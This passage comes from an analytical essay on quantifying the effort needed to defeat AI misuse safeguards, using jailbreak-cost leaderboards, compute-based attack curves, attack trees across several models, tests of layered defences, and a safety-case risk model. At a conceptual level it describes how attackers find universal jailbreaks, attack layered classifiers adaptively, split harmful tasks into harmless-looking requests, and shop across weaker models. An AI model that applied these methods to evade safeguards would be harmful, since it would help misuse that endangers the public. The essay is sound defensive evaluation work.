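| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
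| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For Grok 4.5, which domain is weakest depends on how cost is measured. The announcement names cyber, where jailbreaks cost an average of only $24 each. But by the estimated cost of finding the first jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which the search succeeded. This difference could arise if many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates.

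The estimates also vary considerably with the assumptions. The median estimate across the five domains ranges from $122 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on how many requests the screen uses. Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break at every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking of the two models is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

### When a search finds nothing

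Every entry for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is ">$14.2k", because no candidate was universal in any domain. These results are right-censored, and the figure comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose that a proportion *p* of all possible candidates would work. The chance of drawing *n* at random and finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

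since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such candidates work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least 334 tries on average.

According to the technical report's appendix, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak, if there is one, would cost an attacker $14,200 or more. This claim is too strong because the rule of three puts a lower bound on the average cost, and many attackers will spend less than the average. If exactly 0.3% of candidates work, about a quarter of attackers will find one within 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost.

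The limit also applies only to random draws from this pool. The 500 failures of the expert's candidates give a separate limit of 0.6% for that kind of search. Neither limit covers attacks that adapt to a model's answers, such as the AI Security Institute's automated technique. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, although they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A skilled person might also be cheaper than a random search, since the seven-hour attack by the institute's expert would cost about $1,400 in wages.

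The body of the technical report makes a narrower claim, about a systematic attacker who follows FAR.AI's methodology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly limits its cost estimate of more than $14,000 to finding a jailbreak "in this way".

The formula can't reproduce the $14,200 figure, which is the same for all four models even though their prices per request differ. The figure is also the same with and without the screen. When almost no candidate works, an attacker who screens should need about eight requests per candidate instead of 103, so screening should cut the cost by a factor of up to 13. The two costs would match only if nearly every candidate passed the screen, which is implausible for models that resisted all of them.

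Grok 4.5's biology entry shows the size of the problem. The random search cost about $3,700 for at least 40,000 requests, or no more than 9 cents each. At that price, 334 candidates would cost about $240 if the screen rejected them all, and about $3,100 without the screen. The duplicate correction can't help here, because it is undefined when there are no successes to compare. The biology entries are also doubtful because FAR.AI's graders missed a third of the real successes in that domain.

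FAR.AI compares $58 with this ceiling to claim that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. The candidate counts are a sounder basis for comparison. If at most 0.3% of random candidates could work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, then random candidates worked on Grok 4.5 at least 21 times as often as on either. The same calculation for the expert's candidates gives a factor of at least 128. A gap of more than a hundredfold is therefore credible for experienced attackers when measured in candidates tried, though not necessarily in dollars.

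### Effort in computer operations

Prices change when a developer revises its fees, so Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack uses instead. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their total includes the target model, any second model that helps write the prompts, and the program that scores the answers.

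The researchers let each attack make up to ten tries per request and recorded, after each try, how many requests had succeeded and how much computation the attack had used. Plotting successes against computation gives a risk-compute curve. This curve is an effort-to-breach distribution with effort measured in operations, except that computation is averaged over all requests. They summarise it by the computation at which half the requests have succeeded.

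The researchers compared two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, under two attacks. One attack uses the model's internal calculations, so it needs the model's weights, while the other only applies ready-made templates.

| Attack | Operations to reach 50%, small model | Operations to reach 50%, large model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | 20 trillion | 400 trillion | 20-fold |
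| Ready-made templates | 8.2 trillion | 22.8 trillion | 2.8-fold |

Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the larger model's size. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes roughly 15 times as much computation, even if the model is no better at refusing. The larger model did resist the attack somewhat better, with the success rate after ten tries falling from 99% to 73%. But the template attack still succeeded 94% of the time, so an attacker could avoid most of the extra computation by switching to it.

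Safety training had mixed effects on another model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. After training, the template attack needed slightly more computation to reach 50%, up from 21.2 trillion operations to 24.5 trillion. But the attack on the model's internals, which had never reached 50% before training, reached it after 189 trillion operations. A developer who tested only with templates would have missed this. The computation needed for the template attack on the trained model also varied about fivefold by subject, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least.

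In absolute terms, all of these attacks took very little computation and money. The template attack on the 7-billion-parameter model used about 2⁴⁴ operations, far fewer than the 2⁵⁶ guesses needed to try every DES key. The more expensive attack took at most ten GPU-hours for 200 requests with ten tries each, or at most 15 cents a request at $3 per GPU-hour. The computation required therefore did little to protect these small models, and the curves are more useful for comparing attacks than for judging whether an attacker could afford one. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test leading commercial models or attacks designed to get around a specific defence.

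### Success rates with a penalty for effort

Another approach keeps the familiar success rate but takes something off for effort. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count how many times an attack has to call the target model, because each call gives the developer's monitoring another chance to notice. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (*K* / *N*)²,

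where *K* is the number of calls after the first and *N* is the maximum allowed. Averaging over all requests gives the adjusted success rate.

Menon and Cheng tested three attacks on three small models. One attack used a single call, so its scores didn't change. Scores for the second, which had a budget of 250 steps, fell by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Scores for the third, which had a budget of 20 steps, fell by 3.4 to 12 points, which Menon and Cheng attribute to a higher cost per step.

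The formula doesn't include a cost per step, but the results suggest a simpler explanation. The adjustment lowered the third attack's success rate from 17% to 13.6% on one model, from 31% to 24.8% on another, and from 60% to 48% on the last. Each is a drop of exactly one fifth, the largest penalty the formula allows, so every success must have counted as using the whole budget. The adjusted rate for this attack is therefore the ordinary rate multiplied by 0.8 and adds no information about effort.

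The penalty is also very mild. If two attacks each work on half of all requests, but one makes a single call per request and the other makes 250, their adjusted rates are 50% and 40%, even though they need an average of 2 and 500 calls per success. If detection is the concern, the chance of detection would be a better basis for the penalty. If monitoring has a 2% chance of catching each call, an attacker has a 67% chance of making 20 calls unnoticed but less than a 1% chance of making 250.

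### Training steps for open-weight models

Monitoring can't catch anyone who has downloaded a model's weights. They can also retrain the model to comply with harmful requests, so researchers measure its tamper resistance by how much retraining it withstands. They count either training steps (single updates to the weights) or tokens of training text.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained from the start on data filtered to remove dangerous material resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining. None of the earlier studies in its comparison had tried that much retraining, but the figures are hard to compare because researchers set up their attacks differently.

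Even this record amounts to a modest sum of money. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens would take about 10¹⁹ operations for a model with 7 billion parameters. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 35 hours, for roughly $105. The attacker would also need suitable training text and the skill to use it, which could easily cost more than the computation.

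A count of steps or tokens also covers only attacks that involve training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that attackers can get past some of these defences without any training, and argues that they would probably try this first.

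## The cheapest path through layered safeguards

An attacker usually has to get past several safeguards and can choose among several models. The total effort therefore depends on how the efforts needed to defeat each safeguard combine. Security engineers work this out with an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced the method with the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. Below it are four ways to do it: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it is easy to open later. The thief needs only one of these, so they meet at an OR node. An AND node joins steps that are all necessary. For example, to overhear the combination, a thief has to listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud.

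The analyst estimates the cost of each step at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. Costs add at an AND node, because the attacker pays for every step. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, because the attacker can choose that one. The value at the top is the cost of the cheapest attack. This depends on who is attacking, so before the calculation the analyst removes the branches that a particular attacker wouldn't use. For example, Schneier notes that bored graduate students usually don't bribe or blackmail people.

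Schneier also drew an attack tree for PGP, an email encryption program. In that tree, recording a user's passphrase took far less work than breaking a 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit RSA key, so the choice between the two key lengths, which PGP users worried about, made no difference.

### Calculating from the bottom up

In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) gave these diagrams an exact meaning. They treat a tree as shorthand for a list of possible attacks, each a collection of basic steps. An attack's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, and the tree's value is the cost of the cheapest attack.

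Writing out the list is rarely practical. If a goal has ten necessary parts and each part has ten alternatives, there are ten billion possible attacks. The bottom-up method gets the same answer from the 100 basic steps by applying one rule to every node *v*:

- if *v* is a basic step, cost(*v*) is the analyst's estimate;
- if *v* is an AND node, cost(*v*) is the sum of its branches' costs;
- if *v* is an OR node, cost(*v*) is the smallest of its branches' costs.

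The shortcut works because adding the same effort to two alternatives doesn't change which takes less: *a* + min(*b*, *c*) = min(*a* + *b*, *a* + *c*). The same method works for other measures with this property. For the skill an attack requires, an AND node takes the maximum instead of the sum, because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can manage the rest.

The bottom-up method can go wrong when one step serves two purposes. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, imagine an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. She can distract the guard at the turnstile ($30) and follow an employee through the door ($80), or she can forge a badge ($100) that works on both. The method picks the cheaper option at each barrier and gives $110. The cheapest attack actually costs $100, but the method misses it because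 it counts the cost of the badge twice.

Jailbreaks create the same problem. If a project needs a model's help at two stages and one jailbreak works for both, the attacker only has to find it once, and reusing it takes much less effort. A tree that lists "find a jailbreak, 40 hours" under both stages would count the search twice and give a total of 80 hours.

Correcting for shared steps is difficult because the best choice at one node can depend on choices elsewhere in the diagram. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, proved that finding the smallest successful attack in such a diagram is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm turns the diagram into a chart of yes-or-no decisions about each step and looks for the route that takes the least effort. The chart is usually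 compact but can become enormous in the worst case. Skill ratings avoid the problem because counting the same step twice doesn't change the maximum skill required. A tree for AI safeguards will probably have few enough steps for a computer to handle, and estimating the effort for each step will be harder.

### An example with three models

Suppose an attacker wants harmful help that any of three models could give. This example uses invented numbers.

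| Route | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defended model | Account that survives bans (5 hours), bypass of refusal training (2), bypass of classifiers (40) | 47 hours |
| Weaker provider | Bypass of all safeguards (3) | 3 hours |
| Open-weight model | Setting it up and removing its refusals (8) | 8 hours |

The attacker needs every step on the first route but only one of the three routes, so the least effort is

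min(5 + 2 + 40, 3, 8) = 3 hours.

If the first developer makes its classifiers twice as hard to bypass, its own route rises to 87 hours, but the minimum is still 3. Removing the classifiers wouldn't change the minimum either, since the first route would still take 7 hours. If the weaker provider's safeguards took 30 hours to defeat instead of 3, the minimum would rise only to 8 hours, because the attacker would switch to the open-weight model.

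An average failure rate can hide this weak spot. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests go to the well-defended model, which answers 0.1% of them, and 10% go to the weaker provider's model, which answers half. Overall, about 5% of the requests get an answer. That figure is a fair summary if people choose a model without considering its safeguards, but an attacker who knows the difference will send every request to the weaker model and get an answer half the time.

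FAR.AI draws the same conclusion. The cost of breaking the models on its leaderboard varies more than a hundredfold, and Timm and colleagues warn that attackers stopped by one model could "shop around" for another. They propose that every leading model meet a minimum standard, built from defences that some developers already use. In the example, this standard would strengthen the weaker provider's safeguards but would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

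Attackers use more than one model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine automated phishing they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation.

Attackers don't always choose the model with the weakest safeguards. The security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article, the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with open-weight DeepSeek models, and all four got around the safeguards. If access were all that mattered, they could have used only the open-weight models. Perhaps Claude's safeguards took little effort to pass, or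 perhaps the groups thought a more capable model was worth the extra effort.

### When the alternatives are less capable

The three-hour answer assumes that all three models are equally useful. If they aren't, the tree should also include the work the attacker still has to do after getting the model's help. The next table adds invented figures for two tasks. Each total is the hours needed for access plus the hours of remaining work.

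| Route | Access | Easy task: remaining work | Easy task: total | Hard task: remaining work | Hard task: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended model | 47 | 10 | 57 | 10 | 57 |
| Weaker provider | 3 | 20 | **23** | 200 | 203 |
| Open-weight model | 8 | 25 | 33 | 120 | 128 |

The weaker provider is still the route that takes the least effort for the easy task, so stronger classifiers on the best model don't raise the attacker's minimum. For the hard task, the best model takes the least effort despite its strong safeguards, and doubling the strength of its classifiers raises the minimum from 57 hours to 97.

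That benefit stops once the classifiers take 111 hours to bypass. The first route then takes 128 hours, the same as the open-weight route, so strengthening the classifiers further doesn't slow this attacker. The limit falls as the alternatives improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open-weight models is helping it close the AI capability gap with the United States. A complete tree would also have a branch for doing the work without AI, which sets a limit even when no other model can help.

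Many tests of safeguards use easy tasks. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, could complete more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. A larger model that refuses those requests does little to slow down anyone who can run Qwen2.5-7B instead.

Brown and colleagues therefore looked for biology questions that weak models usually got wrong, a safety-trained model refused, and strong models without safeguards answered the same way. Only 50 of 4,800 candidates passed the filtering. Safeguards on the best models matter most for questions like these, and the question set will need updating as small models improve.

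An attacker may also be able to split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, and so get a strong model's help without breaking its safeguards. In the tree, this is a separate route that skips the 40-hour step, so testers who time only jailbreaks will miss it.

### How effort combines across layers

The 47 hours for the well-defended model assume that the attacker can solve each layer separately and then combine the solutions. Without that assumption the total could be far higher or somewhat lower. A lock with three dials, each with 100 positions, shows the range:

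- If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, a thief needs at most 300 tries. Effort adds.
- If the lock gives no sign until all three numbers are right, she may need a million. Effort multiplies.
- If all three dials have the same number and she knows it, she needs at most 100. The second and third dials add nothing.

A fourth dial would add 100 tries in the first case, multiply the total by 100 in the second, and make no difference in the third.

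The second case matches layers-of-protection arithmetic, in which failure probabilities multiply. The product describes an attacker's effort only if she has to get past every layer in the same attempt and a failure gives her no information about which layer stopped her.

Developers can limit how much an attacker learns by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the request. But in 2025, users of one leading commercial model could tell which layer had stopped them, as McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) noted in *STACK*. In their experiments, an attack designed for layered safeguards succeeded on 71% of a set of very harmful requests, although the same layers had stopped a strong conventional attack every time.

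The total effort can also be higher than the sum of the efforts needed to beat each layer separately. A change that gets a request past one layer may make another layer more likely to block it, or make the answer less useful. The attacker then needs a combination of changes that gets past every layer and still produces a useful answer, which may be much harder to find than three separate solutions.

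How often does one attack pass several layers? Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured something close to this for AI agents, which are models that act on a computer by themselves. Developers often check each action before it runs, using fixed rules, other AI models acting as judges, or both. Yang expresses the combined protection as an equivalent number of independent layers:

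*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

Here *P* is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. Two independent layers give *n* = 2.

Yang tested the checks on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions and together missed 5.2%, whereas independent judges would together have missed 1.1%. The pair was therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. The fixed rules alone missed slightly more than either judge, 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, equivalent to about 2.1 independent layers. Different kinds of check seem to make different mistakes, while two AI judges tend to overlook the same actions.

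However, nobody in Yang's test was trying to defeat the checks. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so a value near 2 does not guarantee protection against someone looking for a weakness the checks share.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used an adaptive attacker, a program that searches for prompts that work against each defence. They put seven safeguards around a small open-weight model and tested them singly and in combination on 100 harmful requests.

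| Safeguards | Requests that got through |
|---|---|
| Best single safeguard (a separate AI model that screens prompts and answers) | 3% |
| All seven together | 2% |
| Best of the other six | 65% |
| The other six together, estimated from separate tests | 47% |
| The other six together, measured | 57% |

Almost all the protection came from one layer. The other six helped one another, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone. Even the best safeguard looked much weaker against a second kind of attack, which got through 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

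The seven layers together also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, while the unprotected model refused 8%. The target was an old, weakly trained model, so these percentages are a poor guide to current commercial systems. But a developer who wants to know how well several layers work together should attack them together, because separate tests made this combination look stronger than it was.

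### Detection, skill and countermeasures

Attackers care about more than hours. Suppose the three routes in the worked example give equally useful help, but the attacker has a 60% chance of getting caught on the well-defended model, a 30% chance with the weaker provider, and no chance with an open-weight model on her own computer. The first route now takes the most hours and carries the most risk. The choice between the other two depends on whether she would rather save five hours with the weaker provider or avoid the risk with the open-weight model. Analysts call the attacks that no other attack beats on every count the Pareto front. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that the bottom-up method can calculate the whole front at once for a tree without shared steps.

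An attacker's risk of detection grows with every step along a route, and trying several models adds to it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which an attacker must find a vulnerable model before she draws enough attention for someone to stop her.

A team can also change the result. One person needs 47 hours for the well-defended model, but three people who divide the steps could finish in 40 if the steps don't depend on one another. The total labour is still 47 hours, so anyone who includes times in a tree should specify whether they are hours of labour or elapsed hours.

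Countermeasures often achieve less than they seem to. In Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person better might raise the price of the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then cost only $60,000 because the thief would switch to threats.

Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, in *Foundations of attack-defense trees*, include the defender's moves in the diagram. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) assigns costs to both sides, so a defender can look for the lowest-cost way to impose a high cost on the attacker. *How hard can it be?* (2024) represents a preventive measure as an extra step the attacker must complete.

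The defender's spending needs a different calculation. Suppose an attacker needs a fake account and either of two jailbreaks, and that it costs 5 units to stop the fake accounts, 3 to block the first jailbreak and 4 to block the second. Choosing the cheapest defence against each of the two possible attacks costs 3 + 4 = 7, but stopping the accounts defeats both for 5. Mauw and Oostdijk use the cost of defence as an example of a measure for which going through the list of attacks and working up the tree can give different answers. Here working up the tree gives the right answer, because it counts a defence that blocks several attacks only once.

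Uncertainty about the estimates also tends to favour the attacker. Suppose she has two possible jailbreaks, and each is equally likely to take 2 hours or 18, an average of 10. A tree that uses averages gives 10 hours for the pair. But she can try the first for 2 hours, then the second for 2, and return to the first if both fail. That plan takes 7 hours on average. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) lets analysts enter imprecise values instead of single numbers. For AI safeguards, the full effort-to-breach distribution would be better for each step where testers have enough data to estimate it.

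### Paths that nobody thought of

The main objection to attack trees is that they contain only the attacks the analyst thought of. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same doubt about the work factor. Schneier accepts that an analyst may forget an attack, and recommends passing the tree to other people, possibly over several months, and reusing finished trees so that each analyst builds on earlier work.

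Shared lists of known threats can also help. *MATRA* (2026), a method for analysing AI agents, starts from the harm the analyst wants to prevent and fills in the tree from public catalogues of attacks, keeping those that fit the system's design. This makes analysts less likely to overlook a known attack, but the catalogues can't include attacks that haven't been invented yet.

Even if a tree omits some alternatives, it shows that an attack takes *at most* a certain effort, provided the estimates for its steps are correct. Adding a forgotten alternative can lower the minimum but never raise it. The tree can therefore prove that a system is weak, as in the three-hour example, but not that it is strong. Leaving out a necessary step, by contrast, such as the laboratory work that follows a model's advice, makes the attack look easier than it is.

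Red teams can check an attack tree for gaps by comparing their successful attacks with the paths it listed before testing. If three of ten attacks followed paths that weren't on the tree, its estimate of the minimum attacker effort deserves little trust. If all ten were on it, that is encouraging, though less so if the testers had seen the tree or learned their methods from the same catalogues used to build it.

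*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) raises a more practical objection. An attack tree describes a single computer network, but the researchers wanted to estimate how AI changes the risk to a whole class of networks. An attack tree would also have required an unmanageable number of expert estimates. The researchers instead used a short list of stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and assumed that an attacker has to succeed at every stage.

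A single chain of necessary stages is a sensible choice for estimating the risk across thousands of different companies. But it doesn't include alternatives, so it can't show when an attacker will give up on one model and use another. A small tree with a branch for each available model can show this with a few estimates, and a developer could draw one before deciding whether to spend more on its classifiers.

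## From attacker effort to risk

An attack tree gives the hours an attacker needs, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to know how much harm to expect. Clymer and colleagues' 2025 example safety case connects the two. It estimates a year's expected harm in three situations: nobody has the AI model, everybody has it without safeguards, and everybody has it with safeguards. The harm that a release adds is the expected harm when everybody has the model with safeguards minus the expected harm when nobody has it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this approach as one path for developers and says there are others.

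The attackers in the safety case are novices working alone. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

### Evasion-cost curves

Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the project. Red team members then try to get them answered, which gives each person a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. If someone finds a universal jailbreak after 30 hours, their curve stays near zero until then and rises steeply afterward, whereas it climbs slowly if they have to defeat the safeguards separately for each request.

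The rules favour the testers. They can take the requests in any order, split them up, and use jailbreaks they find online or buy. They can also submit an answer every five minutes until the grader accepts one, whereas a real novice has no grader and might lose weeks to a wrong answer. Penalising wrong submissions would be more realistic, but people who test for months eventually learn the right answers. Clymer and colleagues also want contractors to earn a bonus for success and own no shares in the developer, so that they have no reason to hold back.

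Account bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a set number of hours to their total for each ban. A second team finds that number by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try. If a tester works for 20 hours, triggers five bans, and would need six hours for each new account, the total is 50 hours.

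The main test also has to account for the developer repairing its safeguards. The hypothetical developer retrains them every 24 hours, so an attacker might get only a few useful answers from a jailbreak before it stops working. But a tester could submit all the requests in an afternoon. During the test, the developer therefore also retrains after every three fulfilled requests, since experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day.

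Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves into one distribution and extrapolates it past the number of hours anyone has tested. Clymer and colleagues admit this is difficult and prefer tests that continue for as long as the model is in use.

### Time-cost curves and willingness to pay

The next step is to estimate how much those hours matter to an attacker. A time-cost curve, p(t), gives the chance that someone who spends *t* hours on the whole project succeeds. Willingness to pay, f(t), is the distribution of hours that attackers will spend before they stop. With *a* attempts a year and average damage *D* from each success, the expected harm is

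risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. The developer calculates it three times, with a different curve each time: p_none for no AI, p_pre for AI without safeguards, and p_post for AI with safeguards. (The paper's formula for the no-AI case prints p_pre by mistake.) The harm added by the release is then

uplift = risk with p_post − risk with p_none.

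Threat experts estimate p_none, and they use tests of the model's abilities to estimate p_pre. The red team's results turn p_pre into p_post. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model makes *Q* requests an hour, so that *r* requests take r/Q hours, and that getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) hours. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but E(r) hours later. Some people will have given up by then.

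### Ten hours and 300 hours

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten people a year attempt a project that takes many months, and each success kills 1,000 people on average. Without AI, nobody has any chance of success in the first 800 hours, and each further 100 hours adds half a percentage point. With an unguarded model, the chance rises by one percentage point for every 100 hours after the first 400. The last two columns add a one-time delay of 10 or 300 hours for finding a universal jailbreak.

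| Hours before giving up | Share of attempts | No AI | AI, no safeguards | Safeguards add 10 hours | Safeguards add 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 600 | 30% | 0% | 2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 1% | 6% | 5.9% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 6% | 16% | 15.9% | 13% |
| **Average chance of success** | | 0.45% | 2.3% | 2.25% | 1.1% |
| **Expected deaths a year** | | 45 | 230 | 225 | 110 |

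The unguarded model adds 185 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that take 10 hours to defeat prevent 5 of them, while safeguards that take 300 hours prevent 120. Most of that benefit comes from people who give up after 600 or 1,000 hours. The 300-hour safeguards have little effect on the most persistent 5%, who then account for 65 of the remaining 110 deaths. The half who quit after 200 hours never succeed in any column, because the project takes longer than that even without safeguards.

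Under the formula, a delay of 700 hours would bring expected deaths back to 45, removing all the uplift, but only if everyone used the model. People who stop at 1,000 hours would not use it at that delay, because they would have no chance of success with it and a 1% chance without it. The delay therefore has to reach 1,000 hours before the model helps nobody in the table.

The average delay can mislead here too. If half the attackers find a jailbreak in 10 hours and the other half need 590, the average is still 300 hours, but the formula's estimate of expected deaths rises from 110 to about 139.

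In one common case, the hours people are willing to spend follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*. A single delay of *E* hours then leaves exp(−E/m) of the unguarded risk, whatever the shape of the time-cost curve. If people will spend an average of 500 hours on a weapons project, a 10-hour delay leaves 98% of the risk and a 300-hour delay leaves 55%. If they will spend an average of only 20 hours on casual misuse such as petty fraud, a 10-hour delay leaves 61%.

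One safeguard can also produce either of the delays in the table. If a jailbreak takes 10 hours to find and works on every request, the delay is 10 hours. If the attacker needs 30 answers and has to spend 10 hours finding a new jailbreak for each, the delay is 300 hours. Developers therefore have a strong reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

### What the safety case has to assume

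The top claim of the safety case is that the release adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. That claim depends on several narrower ones, and testing can check only some of them.

| Claim | Evidence proposed | Could a test check it? |
|---|---|---|
| No other kind of misuse would exceed the limit | Experts' reading of capability tests | Only in part |
| The test requests are like the ones attackers would make | Expert judgement | Only in part |
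| The tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use | Comparison of the two | Yes |
| Red teamers are more able than novices, with equal resources and good incentives | Hiring, pay and access | Yes, by timing novices |
| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | Alignment research and expert argument | Only in part |
| Estimates of attempts, persistence, success and damage are cautious | Expert surveys and some capability tests | Mostly no |
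| The developer can correct a dangerous release within a month | Written policies and a simulation | Yes, by drills |
| The safeguards stay switched on | Written commitments | Yes, by checking logs |

The claim about red teamers matters most, because it lets a developer treat the hours they spend as a minimum for real attackers. The claim is plausible for attackers with no relevant experience, although AISI has not timed novices. But it compares individuals, and a released model faces many attackers who can share what they find. Clymer and colleagues address this by having testers keep searching social media and black markets after release, as an attacker might.

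The claim doesn't cover attackers who aren't novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the five biological case studies concerned dual-use research and the people involved were researchers. Their intentions are uncertain, and Common Dreams reports that Anthropic closed the accounts out of caution. Still, a safety case about untrained people working alone would provide little evidence about researchers like these.

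The one-month limit is an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer needs. To see whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed its limit, because attackers still had months of work to do. A month would be far too long if the harm took only days to carry out.

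A developer that can't repair its safeguards in time can restrict access to the model. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a company can withdraw a leading model under a government order. It is much less certain that a company would withdraw one because its own risk estimate had risen.

The claim that safeguards stay on has already proved false once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker. Nobody has reported that anyone used the gap to work on a weapon. But those 50,000 people needed no effort to evade the classifiers,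 and no amount of red teaming on the public product would have revealed the gap.

### Inputs from surveys

The expert estimates are the least certain part of the calculation. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how wide their range can be. It combines case studies, interviews and a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to estimate the yearly chance that an attacker working alone would cause an epidemic.

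His baseline estimate was 0.15%. He estimated 1.0% if AI models without safeguards helped with planning and enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. The 90% interval for the 1.0% estimate ran from 0.15% to 13%, a roughly 85-fold range. The reviewers' median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

By comparison, increasing the hours from 10 to 300 in the worked example only halved the expected deaths. Better red teaming can't make the final figure precise while the other inputs are this uncertain. Better red teaming is more useful for comparing two sets of safeguards, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out when one risk is divided by the other.

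Some of the inputs have experimental support. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training could match or beat experts on computer-based biology tasks when they had AI help. In an Anthropic trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, though everyone made critical errors.

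Both results concern short tasks at a computer, while p_pre has to cover months of practical work. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said AI's contribution is hard to quantify partly because laboratory work requires hands-on knowledge. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the chances of passing each stage of an attack, and argues that even very large help with information may barely raise the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain difficult. It adds that laboratory automation could change this.

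The model also assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how long the project takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests this is too narrow, at least for hacking. In seven of its nine scenarios, AI raised the estimated risk, and the increases came from more attackers, more attempts, greater damage and better chances of success. If the AI model in the worked example also encouraged ten more people a year to try, deaths would rise from 225 to 450, even though its safeguards would take just as many hours to break.

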